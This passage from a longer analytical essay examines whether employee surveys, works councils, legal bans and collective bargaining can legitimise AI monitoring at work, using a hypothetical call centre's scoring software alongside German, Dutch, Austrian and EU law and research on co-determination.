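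This argument gives survey evidence a larger moral role than Simmons would allow, but an employer would struggle to use it. Ticking "acceptable" for call-scoring software is specific support, like approving of one policy. Diffuse support would be a belief that the firm makes its decisions fairly, which few acceptance surveys ask about. The argument also relies on the idea that affirming a state means affirming its power, and according to the paper this does not hold for charities, sports teams or brands. An employee may be proud of her firm for making good products without endorsing its power over her. Even if the argument extended to firms, affirmation binds only the people who give it, for as long as they give it, so it would not bind the 180.

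### Firms as governments

Citizens have to obey laws they voted against, and most people think democratic elections help make this acceptable. If firms are enough like states, a democratic decision at work might bind dissenters too. In 1985 the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in the state, it must also be justified in firms. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) sets out this reasoning as an argument by analogy, which runs as follows when applied to power over people.

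A. Managers have power over employees that is similar to the power officials have over citizens.

B. Being subject to such power is enough to entitle citizens to a say in how the state is run.

C. No difference between firms and states cancels this entitlement at work.

Therefore, employees are entitled to a say in how their firm is run.

Anderson's idea of private government and the open-ended employment contract both support the claim that employers have special authority over employees. Alchian and Demsetz rejected that claim, arguing that employees can "fire" their bosses by quitting. González-Ricoy answers that an employee who quits loses her job, while the boss keeps his.

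A critic of B can say that citizens are entitled to democracy because states use physical force. A firm can dismiss the call handler, but it can't imprison her. González-Ricoy replies that citizens should also control decisions that involve no force, such as a public apology or the use of state land. A critic could object that the state pays for these with taxes it collects by force. But González-Ricoy also imagines a country whose people are so law-abiding that the state never needs to force anyone. Its laws would still shape their lives, so it would still owe them a say. This is a persuasive reason to think that the right to a say doesn't depend on force, though a state that can use force needs tighter control than a firm.

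The objection from exit is aimed at C. Most people don't choose their country and can leave it only with great difficulty, but employees choose their employer and can quit. González-Ricoy replies by comparing firms with towns. Moving to another town is much easier than moving to another country, yet we still expect mayors to face elections. A town's government affects its residents' basic interests every day, and so does an employer. Being free to leave therefore does not remove the need for a say. González-Ricoy accepts that leaving a job is generally easier than emigrating, and this weakens the case for giving a say to employees who can easily find other work.

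One objection is that shareholders should make the decisions because they provide the money. By that reasoning, only people who pay a lot of tax should vote. This view was once respectable, and John Jay, the first Chief Justice of the United States, liked to say that the people who owned the country ought to govern it. The sociologist Ferreras has defended the comparison between firms and states with the political theorist Hélène Landemore. In *Democratizing the Corporation*, Ferreras (2023) adds that shareholders own shares, but nobody owns the corporation. Ferreras also sees workers as investors because they invest their labour, and as the only investors whom the firm governs.

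The legal point is less decisive than it looks, because shareholders usually have the right to elect the board whether or not they own the corporation. A defender of that right can say that shareholders took a risk in return for it, and Nozick would add that workers who want to run a firm are free to start or buy one. But owning a firm's assets mainly gives control over things. A firm can reasonably decide what software its laptops run, but this doesn't settle how it may judge the people using them.

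The efficiency objection to workplace democracy is that firms exist because giving orders is cheaper than negotiating every task. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that giving workers seats on company boards would drive away investment and reduce output. According to González-Ricoy, recent studies of European countries with such rules have found no such damage, and some evidence of higher investment and output per worker. These findings count against the prediction, but only for a modest kind of democracy. In Germany's largest companies, shareholders elect the chairman, who can break a tie, so shareholders keep final control.

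Ferreras wants to go further and give firms two chambers, one representing the people who invest capital and one representing those who invest labour. A sympathetic response, *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory*, warns that the two chambers could end in gridlock. That would be harmful on questions such as whether to replace a failing product, but less so on call scoring, because the firm could carry on assessing calls as it did before.

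Employees can vote for the politicians who write employment law, but if those politicians leave monitoring to employers, the call handler's vote gives her no control over how her employer uses that freedom. Similarly, if voters elected a president for life with unlimited powers, their choice wouldn't make his government democratic.

On balance, the argument gives employees a good claim to some say, though other considerations can outweigh that claim. It does not require a vote on every piece of software, since states don't hold a referendum on every rule. It also doesn't justify relying on a survey, because governments that commission polls still have to hold elections. An employer that rejects the comparison with states, perhaps because it thinks managers should simply manage, gives up the best reason for thinking that 420 employees could outvote 180.

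### Good reasons without agreement

Some philosophers think agreement matters less than whether a rule is good for the people who have to follow it. Raz argued that an authority is legitimate mainly if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. A device that warns a lorry driver when she is getting drowsy fits Raz's account well. She has strong reason to avoid a crash, tired people are poor judges of how tired they are, and the device is useful to her whether or not she agreed to it. An idle-time log that helps the firm raise her targets is much harder to defend on these grounds.

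The tests of necessity and proportionality in data protection law apply a similar idea. If the hypothetical firm says it scores calls to settle disputes with customers, the scoring is unnecessary, because a recording would settle them just as well. If the activity logger is meant to raise output, it may not do so, since Siegel and colleagues found almost no link between monitoring and performance.

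A survey can help the firm judge whether monitoring is proportionate by showing how much people mind it. But the overall percentage is a poor guide, because mild approval from 420 people doesn't cancel out serious distress among a few of the other 180. The firm would learn more by asking who objects, how strongly and why.

Unlike consent, this view protects people who are too frightened to refuse and people who don't know what they are agreeing to. Its weakness is that the employer is usually the first to judge the reasons. Serco, for example, decided that it needed to scan its employees' faces, and a regulator disagreed only years later.

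Simmons also uses the example of a useful business to argue that good reasons may not amount to a right to rule. Immanuel Kant thought good reasons were enough in politics, because nobody's rights are secure without a state and everyone therefore has a duty to live under one. Simmons objects that this doesn't explain why a person must obey the particular state she lives in. Nobody has a duty to work in a call centre, so Kant's argument gives employers little help even if it succeeds for states.

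### Protections that workers cannot sign away

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Consent is not an exception, so a firm that used such software for any other reason would break the law even if every employee had agreed to it. Similarly, employees in most rich countries cannot legally agree to work for less than the minimum wage.

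The ban was missing from the Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, and has applied since 2 February 2025. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act prohibits practices that nobody can use without putting fundamental rights at risk. Under Recital 44, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the reasons for the ban are that emotion recognition systems can be intrusive and discriminatory, and that the imbalance of power at work means their results could lead to people being treated badly.

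The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is narrower than it sounds. Two days after it took effect, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes as non-binding in *Prohibited practices*. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the guidelines leave customers outside the ban, so a call centre may use voice recognition to track whether callers are angry. An employer can also use AI to warn a pilot or driver who is getting tired, because pain and fatigue don't count as emotions.

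The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act defines emotion recognition to include inferring people's intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The ban might therefore not cover software that tries to infer from an employee's voice whether she is planning to resign.

The medical exception is narrow too. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the guidelines exclude general wellbeing from it, so a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains illegal. If Amellio, the fictional wellbeing app, inferred people's moods from its wearable sensor, an employer in the EU probably could not offer it, even with the careful consent process the study's participants discussed.

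Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover systems that infer emotions from text, because they don't use biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour), according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Qualtrics's passive listening looks for burnout in emails and chat messages, so it seems to fall outside the ban, while software that looked for burnout in the same employees' voices would be illegal. An employee who doesn't want her employer to know she is miserable has much the same objection to both. Data protection law still applies to the text analysis, but under that law the employer can argue that its interests outweigh hers.

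A ban is more open to the charge of paternalism than a rule that protects people who refuse. Some call handlers might like software to tell them when they sound stressed, and the law stops their employer from providing it. The best reply is that a ban protects colleagues who don't want the software in a way that a right to refuse does not. If 990 people sign up to have their moods analysed, the ten who don't will stand out, and a manager may wonder what they are hiding. The others also lose little from a ban if the software is unreliable, and there are serious doubts about whether anyone can read emotions accurately from a face or voice.

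That reply would not justify banning all monitoring that some people dislike. It is strongest where the harm is serious, the benefit to workers is small and refusing would reveal something about a person, and attendance records meet none of these conditions.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the EU to adopt a longer list of protections in its planned Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission was expected to present in early December 2026. Their list includes bans on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity, a right to independent human review, and a duty to suspend systems that cause harm. Employers would remain responsible for software bought from vendors. These protections would apply to employees whether or not they had answered a survey.

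Even if the list were long, the firm could respect every item on it and still have to decide whether to score five calls a month or fifty, and whether to ignore a silence on the line or deduct points for it. There are good reasons for more than one answer, and the people who take the calls know things about those silences that management doesn't.

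## Works councils and their power to agree or refuse

If the firm of 1,000 were in Germany and its staff had elected a works council, management could not decide alone how the software treats a silence on the line. A works council is a body that a workplace's employees elect to represent them, with legal rights to receive information, give its opinion and, on some matters, withhold its agreement. Staff can elect one wherever at least five permanent employees have a vote, and elections are normally held every four years. The council at a firm of 1,000 has 13 members, and the firm pays three of them to do council work full time.

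The council can refuse much more easily than the call handler. German law protects its members from dismissal in almost all circumstances, and nobody on the staff loses a job because the council says no. Its members can also demand documents and take paid time to study them. A council therefore meets premises 3 and 4, on freedom and information, more easily than an employee alone with a consent form. Premise 5 is harder to meet, because the council's answer also has to apply to people who disagree with it.

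### From the first notice to a signed agreement

If management wants to introduce call-scoring software, Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act requires it to inform the works council during planning. The section has mentioned AI by name since 2021. Covington (2026), in a checklist for employers, adds that the duty to supply documents lasts for the whole project and that the council can enforce it in court. The EU's AI Act also requires employers to tell the council and the affected employees before they start using a high-risk system, which includes software that evaluates people's work.

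Few council members can judge a vendor's claims about how accurately its software scores a regional accent. Under section 80(3), a council that needs outside advice usually has to show that the advice is necessary. Ranft and Wannöffel (2026) explain in their annotated model agreement on AI, *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, that since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary when a council has to assess an AI system. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the cost.

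The council's main power comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which gives it co-determination over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Co-determination means that the employer may not act without the council's agreement or a ruling that replaces it. The Act refers to devices "intended" for monitoring, but the Federal Labour Court has long applied it to any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. An employer therefore can't avoid the council by promising not to look at individual scores. If management switches the software on anyway, the council can ask a court to order it switched off.

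This power has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did. The council's say depends on what the employer can observe, and a tool's use of AI is not enough by itself.

Section 94 also gives the council a say over general principles for assessing employees, which would include the rule that deducts points for silence. The same section covers standard questionnaires that collect personal information from staff. An anonymous, voluntary opinion survey probably falls outside it, but management would need the council's agreement to the questions if it put names on its acceptance survey.

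If talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If they can't agree, a court chooses the chair. The members first vote without the chair, who votes only if they are still tied after further discussion. The board's decision then replaces the agreement the two sides could not reach. The employer pays for the board, and either side can challenge the decision in court.

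A German council's refusal is therefore weaker than a veto. It moves the decision from management to a board on which management has half the ordinary seats. A firm with a good reason to score a sample of calls will probably get its system in some form. A firm that wants to score every call and dismiss the lowest scorers risks a decision it likes less than a compromise. Most of the council's influence thus comes from the prospect of going to the board, which neither side wants to pay for or wait for.

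When the two sides agree, they sign a works agreement. It binds everyone in the workplace except senior executives, so it also covers the 180 who called the software unacceptable. An employee can't give up a right under the agreement unless the council agrees. If the agreement bans the use of scores in discipline, a manager can't avoid the ban by asking the call handler to sign a form, even with the covering letter that threatened her with dismissal.

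### What an agreement on call scoring would say

The model agreement covers the purpose of an AI system, impact assessment, a pilot phase, protection against monitoring of performance and behaviour, data protection, and employees' rights. A council with a competent adviser might aim for similar terms on call scoring.

| Subject | Possible term | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The firm uses scores only to coach handlers and to check that they give customers legally required information | Using the same scores later to raise targets or choose people for redundancy |
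| Data | The software scores ten calls a month for each handler, only she and her team leader see the results, and the firm deletes them after 60 days | Building a permanent record of every conversation |
| Discipline | No warning, transfer or dismissal may rest on a score | A manager treating the software's grade as proof of poor work |
| Review | A handler can ask a person to score the call again, and a joint committee examines the system after a six-month pilot and before each major update | Errors that nobody has the job of correcting |

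Workers in the American deliberative poll wanted tracking with conditions attached, and a works agreement can supply them.

The term on discipline protects workers less than it appears to. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a foundry worker accused of leaving before a shift began and claiming pay for it. The employer's evidence included video from the factory gate. The court held that an employer and a works council cannot decide which evidence a court may consider, and that the video could be used as evidence of deliberate misconduct even if the surveillance had not fully complied with data protection law. A ban on using scores would still bind managers day to day, and the council could enforce it. But the works agreement probably would not keep a recorded call out of court if the call showed a handler committing fraud.

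The term on review matters more for AI than it did for older machines, because a vendor can change how the software scores calls long after the agreement is signed. Deutsche Telekom has tried to address this by treating agreement as a continuing process. Its management and group works council signed a statement of principles on AI in October 2022. A board with equal numbers from each side meets every four weeks and grades planned AI systems by their risk to employees. Systems at the lowest level can usually go ahead under the existing IT agreement, but for any higher level the two sides usually have to renegotiate parts of it.

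According to Ranft and Wannöffel, Telekom's council uses its legal rights as a safety net when these discussions reveal a risk to staff. They also point out that the method needs an organisation able to support it. A small council whose members all have ordinary jobs can't easily examine a new system every month.

The employer or the works council can end an agreement with three months' notice, unless it sets a different notice period. On subjects that a conciliation board could decide, including monitoring, its terms then stay in force until the two sides replace them. Management therefore can't end a ban on using scores in discipline just by giving notice.

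### What employer and council cannot agree to

The EU's Court of Justice set a limit on works agreements in December 2024, in case C-65/23. In 2017 a German company was testing HR software made by Workday, the firm behind the survey on AI agents. A works agreement let the company send its American parent a few details about each employee, such as name, start date and work telephone number, but it also sent salaries, home addresses, dates of birth and tax numbers. One employee, who chaired the works council, sued for damages.

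German law allows works agreements to regulate the use of employees' data, and the German court asked whether such an agreement must also satisfy the rest of the GDPR. The Court of Justice held that it must, including the GDPR's general principles, its list of legal grounds and its special rules on sensitive data such as health records. National courts must also check fully whether the use of data is necessary, even though employers and councils may know their workplace best. The employee had asked for €3,000, and in May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 for his loss of control over the data.

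The council's signature therefore doesn't settle whether the firm of 1,000 needs to score every call. If Serco Leisure had used its face scanners in Germany, a works agreement would have given it a better claim that its staff had a say, but it would still have had to show why cards or fobs were not enough. The council can authorise a system on behalf of the firm and its staff, but the firm must also be able to justify the system to a judge.

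Germany's Federal Labour Court had set a similar limit in 2017, when it overturned a conciliation board's decision that let an insurer continuously record how its claims handlers were working. The court found that this monitoring violated the handlers' right to personality, a constitutional protection of private life and self-expression. Scoring every call closely resembles this monitoring, but the outcome of a case about it would depend on how detailed the scores were and how long the firm kept them.

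The council itself must also vote for the agreement. Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2026), from a German law firm, reports a Federal Labour Court ruling on a works agreement for which the council had never passed a resolution. A chair's signature cannot replace that vote, and the court gave no protection to those who had relied on the agreement, even though everyone had gone along with it for 15 years.

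A ruling reported in November 2026 concerns what a works council can see once a system is running. Cedar News' *German Court Limits Works Councils' Digital Access to Working Time Data* (2026) says that the introduction and use of time-tracking software generally falls under section 87(1) no. 6, but that the court found the council's power under that provision does not automatically extend to every issue connected with the system. The brief report names neither the court nor the case, so it is weak evidence for how other disputes would be decided. It does suggest that a council which wants its own log-in to check scores should write that into the works agreement. The council has a separate general right to information under section 80, but asking management for figures is slower than looking them up and leaves the council dependent on the party it is checking.

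### The Netherlands and Austria

Dutch companies with at least 50 employees must set up a works council. Under article 27 of the Dutch Works Councils Act, the employer needs the council's consent to rules on handling staff data and to systems intended or suitable for monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a judge for permission. The judge may grant it only if the refusal is unreasonable or the employer has compelling organisational, economic or social reasons. If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council has a month to declare the decision void.

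Under the Dutch rule, the employer has to persuade a court that the council was wrong. A German conciliation board starts from the interests of both sides and can write its own compromise. However, a Dutch council's consent does not by itself change individual employment contracts the way a German works agreement does, so a Dutch call handler may still be able to argue that the new rules don't bind her.

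Austrian law divides monitoring into three kinds. The employer can decide alone on measures that don't affect human dignity, such as a simple time clock. It may never use measures that violate dignity, such as cameras in toilets. Measures that "touch" dignity fall in between and need the works council's agreement, and nobody can overrule a refusal. In 2006 the Austrian Supreme Court held that a hospital's fingerprint time clocks belonged to this middle group, so the hospital could not use them without its works council's agreement.

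| | Germany | Netherlands | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs agreement | Technology able to monitor behaviour or performance | Systems aimed at or suitable for monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance | Monitoring that touches human dignity |
| If the council refuses | A conciliation board decides | The employer can ask a judge for permission | The employer cannot go ahead |
| If there is no council | The employer decides, within data protection law | The employer decides, within data protection law | Each affected employee must consent |

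Austria is unusual in requiring individual consent where there is no council. An employee can withdraw her consent in writing at any time and without notice, unless she has agreed in writing to a fixed period. Neither a survey answer nor an American acknowledgement form offers that right. But employees are often badly placed to refuse or withdraw consent, because the person asking for it can dismiss them and Austria's general protection against unfair dismissal does not cover workplaces with fewer than five employees.

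A current dispute in Austria concerns software that people use willingly. In November 2026 the Austrian trade union federation (ÖGB) warned about "Smart Reports", a function from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to ÖGB's *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), the function lets employers analyse how staff use AI and see, for instance, which uses it classes as inefficient or private. With certain settings, employers can link the reports to individual employees.

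Sebastian Klocker, ÖGB's expert on digitalisation, argued that companies might use such tools to monitor and rate staff even when they stress that they do not intend to. The federation, which represents about 1.2 million workers and campaigns for stricter rules, did not describe any employer that had done so. The concern is still fair, because an employee who welcomed an AI assistant has not said whether she accepts reports on how she uses it.

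The settings would matter in law, since reports that name people could affect their dignity, while reports on a whole department might not. ÖGB gives recording people's performance through their work tools as an example of monitoring that requires a works agreement. A German council would have an easier argument, since it need only show that the employer can produce reports on individuals. In either country, the council should ask about such functions when the employer buys the software, because the vendor may add them later in an update that nobody at the firm treats as a new system.

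### How often councils get their say

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre for the digital society, has surveyed firms twice about how these rights are used in practice. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on the 2025 round, which interviewed managers at 440 firms by telephone. In 233 of the firms, the interviewers also spoke to a member of the works council, usually the chair. Every firm had a council and at least 50 employees, and the sample came from industries likely to use AI.

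Of the council members, 53% said that management always or regularly involved them when it introduced new technology. Only 35% said the same about planning, when the firm chooses what to buy and what it will measure. The questions covered new technology in general. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two worlds of co-determination, one cooperative and one in which councils must repeatedly fight for rights they already have by law. A German employer that points to its works council therefore hasn't shown that the council was involved in introducing a technology, since only about half of the members reported regular involvement.

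Agreements specifically on AI are becoming more common. Four firms had one in 2024, and 31 did in 2025. Part of the increase could reflect a different sample, but among the 160 firms that took part both times, the number rose from 2 to 12. Most firms still had no such agreement, even though 62% of the 440 had at least one AI application in regular use. Some had general IT agreements that also covered AI.

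*Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski, 2024), the report on the first round, compares firms by whether management regularly involved the works council. Where it did, about 13% of council members reported disagreement over how far AI could be used to monitor performance, compared with 39% where it did not. Councils that were not regularly involved were also less well informed.

| Council members who said they had enough | Council regularly involved | Council not regularly involved |
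|---|---|---|
| Information from management to understand the AI in use | 41% | 11% |
| Time to study it | 50% | 21% |
| Advice from outside experts | 61% | 36% |
| Personal expertise | 37% | 28% |

Even the better-placed councils mostly lacked information and their own expertise. By 2025, 37% of all council members in firms using AI said they received enough information, up from 25%. But only 17% had used their right to bring in an expert, and 51% had taken no steps to build knowledge of AI.

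Employees seemed more willing to accept AI in firms that involved their works council. In 2024, 24% of managers in those firms rated acceptance among staff as low, compared with 38% of managers elsewhere. Among council members, the figures were 36% and 47%. These reports are second-hand, because nobody interviewed the employees. Managers who get on with their council may also overestimate acceptance, or a friendly workplace may make both the council more involved and staff more relaxed about AI.

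The two reports even differ on whether managers or council members rated acceptance higher in 2024. The first gives managers the higher figure. The second gives nearly the same figures with the groups reversed, which suggests that one report swapped the labels. Reported acceptance rose in both groups between 2024 and 2025, so the rise doesn't depend on which report is right. But the percentages are ratings by managers and council members, and the discrepancy illustrates how far they are from anything employees said themselves.

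*AI Turbo in Operation*, an article on the technology news site Heise, makes a stronger claim about the same study. It reports that employees complain much less often that AI has intensified their work where management involves the council from the start, which it puts at about 53% of cases. This is a correlation, and it can't be based on employees' own answers because the study interviewed only managers and council members. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's own paper also doesn't compare work intensity between firms that involved the council from the start and those that didn't. The link is plausible, but the Heise article is weak evidence for it.

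### Whether councils change anything

Economists have tried to measure the effects of co-determination, which is difficult because firms with councils differ from firms without them. They tend to be larger and older, and staff sometimes elect a council because they expect trouble. In a simple comparison, a council could appear to cause the job losses that led to its election, or high wages that are due to the firm's size.

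Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed the evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), giving most weight to studies that compare similar firms before and after a change in the law. They covered both worker seats on company boards and shop-floor representation. They concluded that the effects on wages, job quality and productivity were either zero or small and positive. This did not match critics' predictions of harm or supporters' hopes for a transformation.

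One of the better tests comes from Finland, where a 1991 law gave employees of firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation in the firm's decision-making. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared firms above and below that size. Employees with the new right were no less likely to quit, and their jobs became at most slightly better. A later extension of shop-floor representation had similarly small effects. Interviews suggested that representatives mainly helped managers and staff share information.

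These findings are a problem for anyone who defends councils only by their results. They are less of a problem for the argument based on the comparison with states, which holds that employees have a claim to a say whether or not it raises their pay. The findings also concern representation as a whole, and a rule that stops managers from using call scores in dismissals could matter a great deal to 200 call handlers without showing up in national wage statistics. Finnish representatives also had less power over monitoring than German councils, which can take a dispute to a board that has the authority to settle it.

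Research on robots is more favourable to councils. Sebastian Findeisen, Oliver Schlenker and Wolfgang Dauth studied how workers fared in German plants that introduced robots. According to *Mitbestimmter Fortschritt nützt allen* (2025), in the unions' research foundation magazine Böckler Impuls, plants with councils had a lower risk of layoffs and provided more training. *Technologisation*, published by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, adds that workers aged 55 and over gained most and that productivity rose more in plants with a council. The researchers took account of workers' earlier careers and other changes at the plant, but plants do not acquire councils at random, so other differences between plants may explain some of the results. The study also concerns workers' jobs alongside robots, not how software evaluates workers.

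The evidence on AI itself is mostly descriptive. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) uses a survey of German council members, many of whom said that AI had reduced workloads. Böckler Impuls (2026) took the findings as a sign that co-determination helps. That may be right, but the survey covered only council members, so it allows no comparison with workplaces that have no council. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which began in November 2025 and runs until September 2028, will link firms' records with new surveys of employers to study how councils affect the AI that firms adopt. The institute calls worker voice "largely unstudied" as a way of steering AI towards workers' interests.

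### The council's claim to speak for everyone

At the firm of 1,000, four employees could in theory accept call scoring on everyone's behalf. The works council has 13 members and can pass a resolution when seven take part, and four of those seven make a majority. If the matter goes to a conciliation board, a chair who has never worked in a call centre may cast the deciding vote.

Parliaments also pass laws with many seats empty, and most people accept those laws because they can vote the members out. Employees can vote out council members too. In the election rounds before 2026, roughly 70 to 80% of eligible employees voted in German council elections, more than the 60% who answered the firm's survey. Employees who don't vote in a council election also know they are leaving the decision to others, unlike those who ignored the survey.

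Being elected gives a works council only weak authority to accept or refuse a particular AI system on workers' behalf. A call handler may have voted for a candidate who promised better shifts, long before anyone mentioned software. If only 200 of a firm's 1,000 staff take calls, the other 800 could also elect a council with nobody from the call centre. A good council would meet the handlers before negotiating. In Krzywdzinski's 2024 data, about two-thirds of firms that regularly involved the council also regularly involved employees directly, compared with about 40% of other firms. This suggests that representation and direct involvement more often occur together than replace each other.

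The handlers who lose the argument keep some protection. The Act requires both employer and council to protect employees' personality rights, and a handler can challenge the agreement in court, as the council chair did over his own data. Simmons would still deny that the firm has a right over someone who never authorised the council, but his objection applies equally to most governments. If elections can bind the people who lose them, there is good reason to accept that a council can bind the 180, within limits.

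Council members can grow too close to management. They work with the same executives for years, the Act requires both sides to cooperate in good faith, and the council may not call a strike. In 2008 a court sentenced Klaus Volkert, the former head of Volkswagen's works council, to prison over a scheme in which the company paid him nearly €2 million in secret bonuses. Such cases are rare, but milder forms of dependence are harder to detect. The low level of conflict in the Weizenbaum Institute's cooperative firms could mean either that both sides had found sensible terms or that the council seldom objected. Staff can at least read a works agreement before the next election, and a rival list of candidates can campaign against it.

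Ranft and Wannöffel cite a representative survey of 2,002 employees in Germany by the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer. Respondents trusted works councils more than management, unions or politicians to introduce AI in employees' interests. Asking whom employees trust is a better use of a survey than asking whether the software is acceptable, because it concerns the body that will decide. Councils may also poll staff themselves, and objections then reach people who can refuse to sign an agreement.

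Lack of expertise is a more serious weakness, because a council that doesn't understand the scoring can't give informed agreement on employees' behalf. The law provides for outside experts, but most councils have not used one. This is partly because the employer has to agree to the cost and may dispute whether the software is AI at all. In 2025, 28% of council members reported disputes about what counts as AI, up from 22% a year earlier. A council can refuse to agree until it has the advice it needs, which halts the project and usually gets management's attention.

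Employers object to that kind of halt. In September 2026 the German employers' confederation called for deadlines on negotiations and for employers to be allowed to decide provisionally in urgent cases, without waiting for the council or the conciliation board. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*, its president, Rainer Dulger, warned that delay costs orders, slows digitalisation and ultimately threatens jobs. He added that councils should represent employees' interests but were not "co-managers". Martin Krzywdzinski, one of the researchers behind the Weizenbaum panel, responded in Heise to the general charge of delay, saying that consultation may occasionally slow a rollout but is worth the time.

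The employers have a point about some decisions, since a factory may lose a contract while a board looks for a date to meet. Call scoring is rarely that urgent, and a provisional right to switch the software on would remove most of the council's bargaining power. The handlers would already be working under the system, and the firm would have little reason to finish the talks. Deadlines are easier to defend, as long as they start after the council has received the documents and found its expert.

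The largest gap is that most German employees have no council. The same newspaper report cites a study by the employer-funded German Economic Institute, which found that 7% of workplaces have one. Because these are mostly large, they cover about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. Staff in the other workplaces have the right to elect a council but have not done so, perhaps because they are content, do not know how to start, or do not want to be the first to suggest it to the boss.

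Ernesto Klengel, who directs the unions' institute for labour law, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that councils are doing their best to limit the risks of AI, but that in the medium term employees will need standards that apply beyond a single firm. Section 87 gives no protection to a call handler in one of the 93% of workplaces without a council. Management can install the software, subject to data protection law and the ban on emotion recognition, and she can ask afterwards what it recorded.

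## Consultation, bargaining and joint design

A firm without a works council still has to decide how much say to give its staff. Before it introduces AI call scoring, it could send an email, run a survey, invite comments on a draft plan, bargain with a union, or set up a committee of managers and call handlers with power over the settings. Managers tend to describe all of these as involving their staff, so the claim means little unless we know what the staff could have changed.

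### A ladder of participation

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on residents' involvement in renewing poor urban neighbourhoods, sorted such involvement into eight rungs by how much power residents had. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to engineer support or to correct people's attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can listen and speak, but officials remain free to ignore them. She called these three rungs tokenism. On the sixth, partnership, the two sides negotiate and share decisions under rules that neither can change alone. Above it are delegated power, where residents have most of the say, and citizen control, where they have all of it.

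The ways an employer can involve its staff fit this ladder fairly well.

| Form | At the firm of 1,000 | Who decides if staff object | Closest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being told | An email announces that call scoring starts on Monday | Management | Informing |
| Being surveyed | Staff rate the software as acceptable or unacceptable | Management | Consultation |
| Being consulted | Representatives comment on a draft plan and management replies | Management, after hearing them | Consultation or placation |
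| Negotiating | A union and management try to reach a written agreement | It depends on what each side can do without a deal | Partnership |
| Deciding jointly | Management needs the agreement of a council or joint committee | Neither side alone | Partnership or delegated power |

Arnstein put attitude surveys on the consultation rung, alongside neighbourhood meetings and public hearings. She distrusted them partly because residents answered without knowing what they could have asked for. Surveys had repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein thought the mothers had asked for something small because they might actually get it, and would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. The firm's survey has the same flaw, because it asked handlers whether the software was acceptable without mentioning that a supervisor could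 listen to five calls a month instead.

A survey can also belong on a lower rung of Arnstein's ladder. If the firm asks staff before it has chosen a vendor, and describes the alternatives, the survey is a modest form of consultation. If the firm has already signed a three-year contract, the answers can change little except how it presents the software. If management runs the survey mainly to announce that 70% of staff accept the system, it is using their answers to engineer support, which is what Arnstein meant by manipulation.

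Writing about health care in 2006, Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum argued that the ladder puts too much weight on power and neglects how people take part and the different kinds of knowledge they bring. A call handler may want an afternoon to explain why calls go silent but not want to sit on a committee. Surveys also reach people whom negotiators forget, an advantage that the ladder hides. A union team of six full-time handlers could agree to a scoring rule that part-timers hate, and a survey might reveal their objection.

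That is a good reason to run surveys alongside negotiations, but a survey alone doesn't show that staff agreed, because agreement requires the power to refuse. A firm's place on the ladder can differ between decisions. It might let a joint committee choose the layout of the handlers' dashboard but only inform staff that low scores will count towards dismissal.

### Asking after the decision

Call centres in the UK's telecommunications and finance industries already use software much like the hypothetical firm's. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, summarise a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. They found that 81.3% of agents faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a conversation is.

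Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Vendors and managers usually said it analysed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives doubted this and suspected it might penalise accents or disadvantage neurodiverse staff. This was hard to settle because the scoring criteria were unclear and many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the software reached its results. According to the representatives, sentiment-related measures could affect variable pay by up to 40%. A handler who normally earns a £250 monthly bonus could lose £100 of it without learning why.

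In many of these workplaces, management consulted union representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, and the representatives then had little influence over how it would affect performance management, pay or discipline. Having a union therefore does not by itself ensure that staff are involved from the start. As Aloisi and De Stefano argue, workers who hear about a system shortly before installation have no real influence over it, and collective bargaining needs to cover both its introduction and its design.

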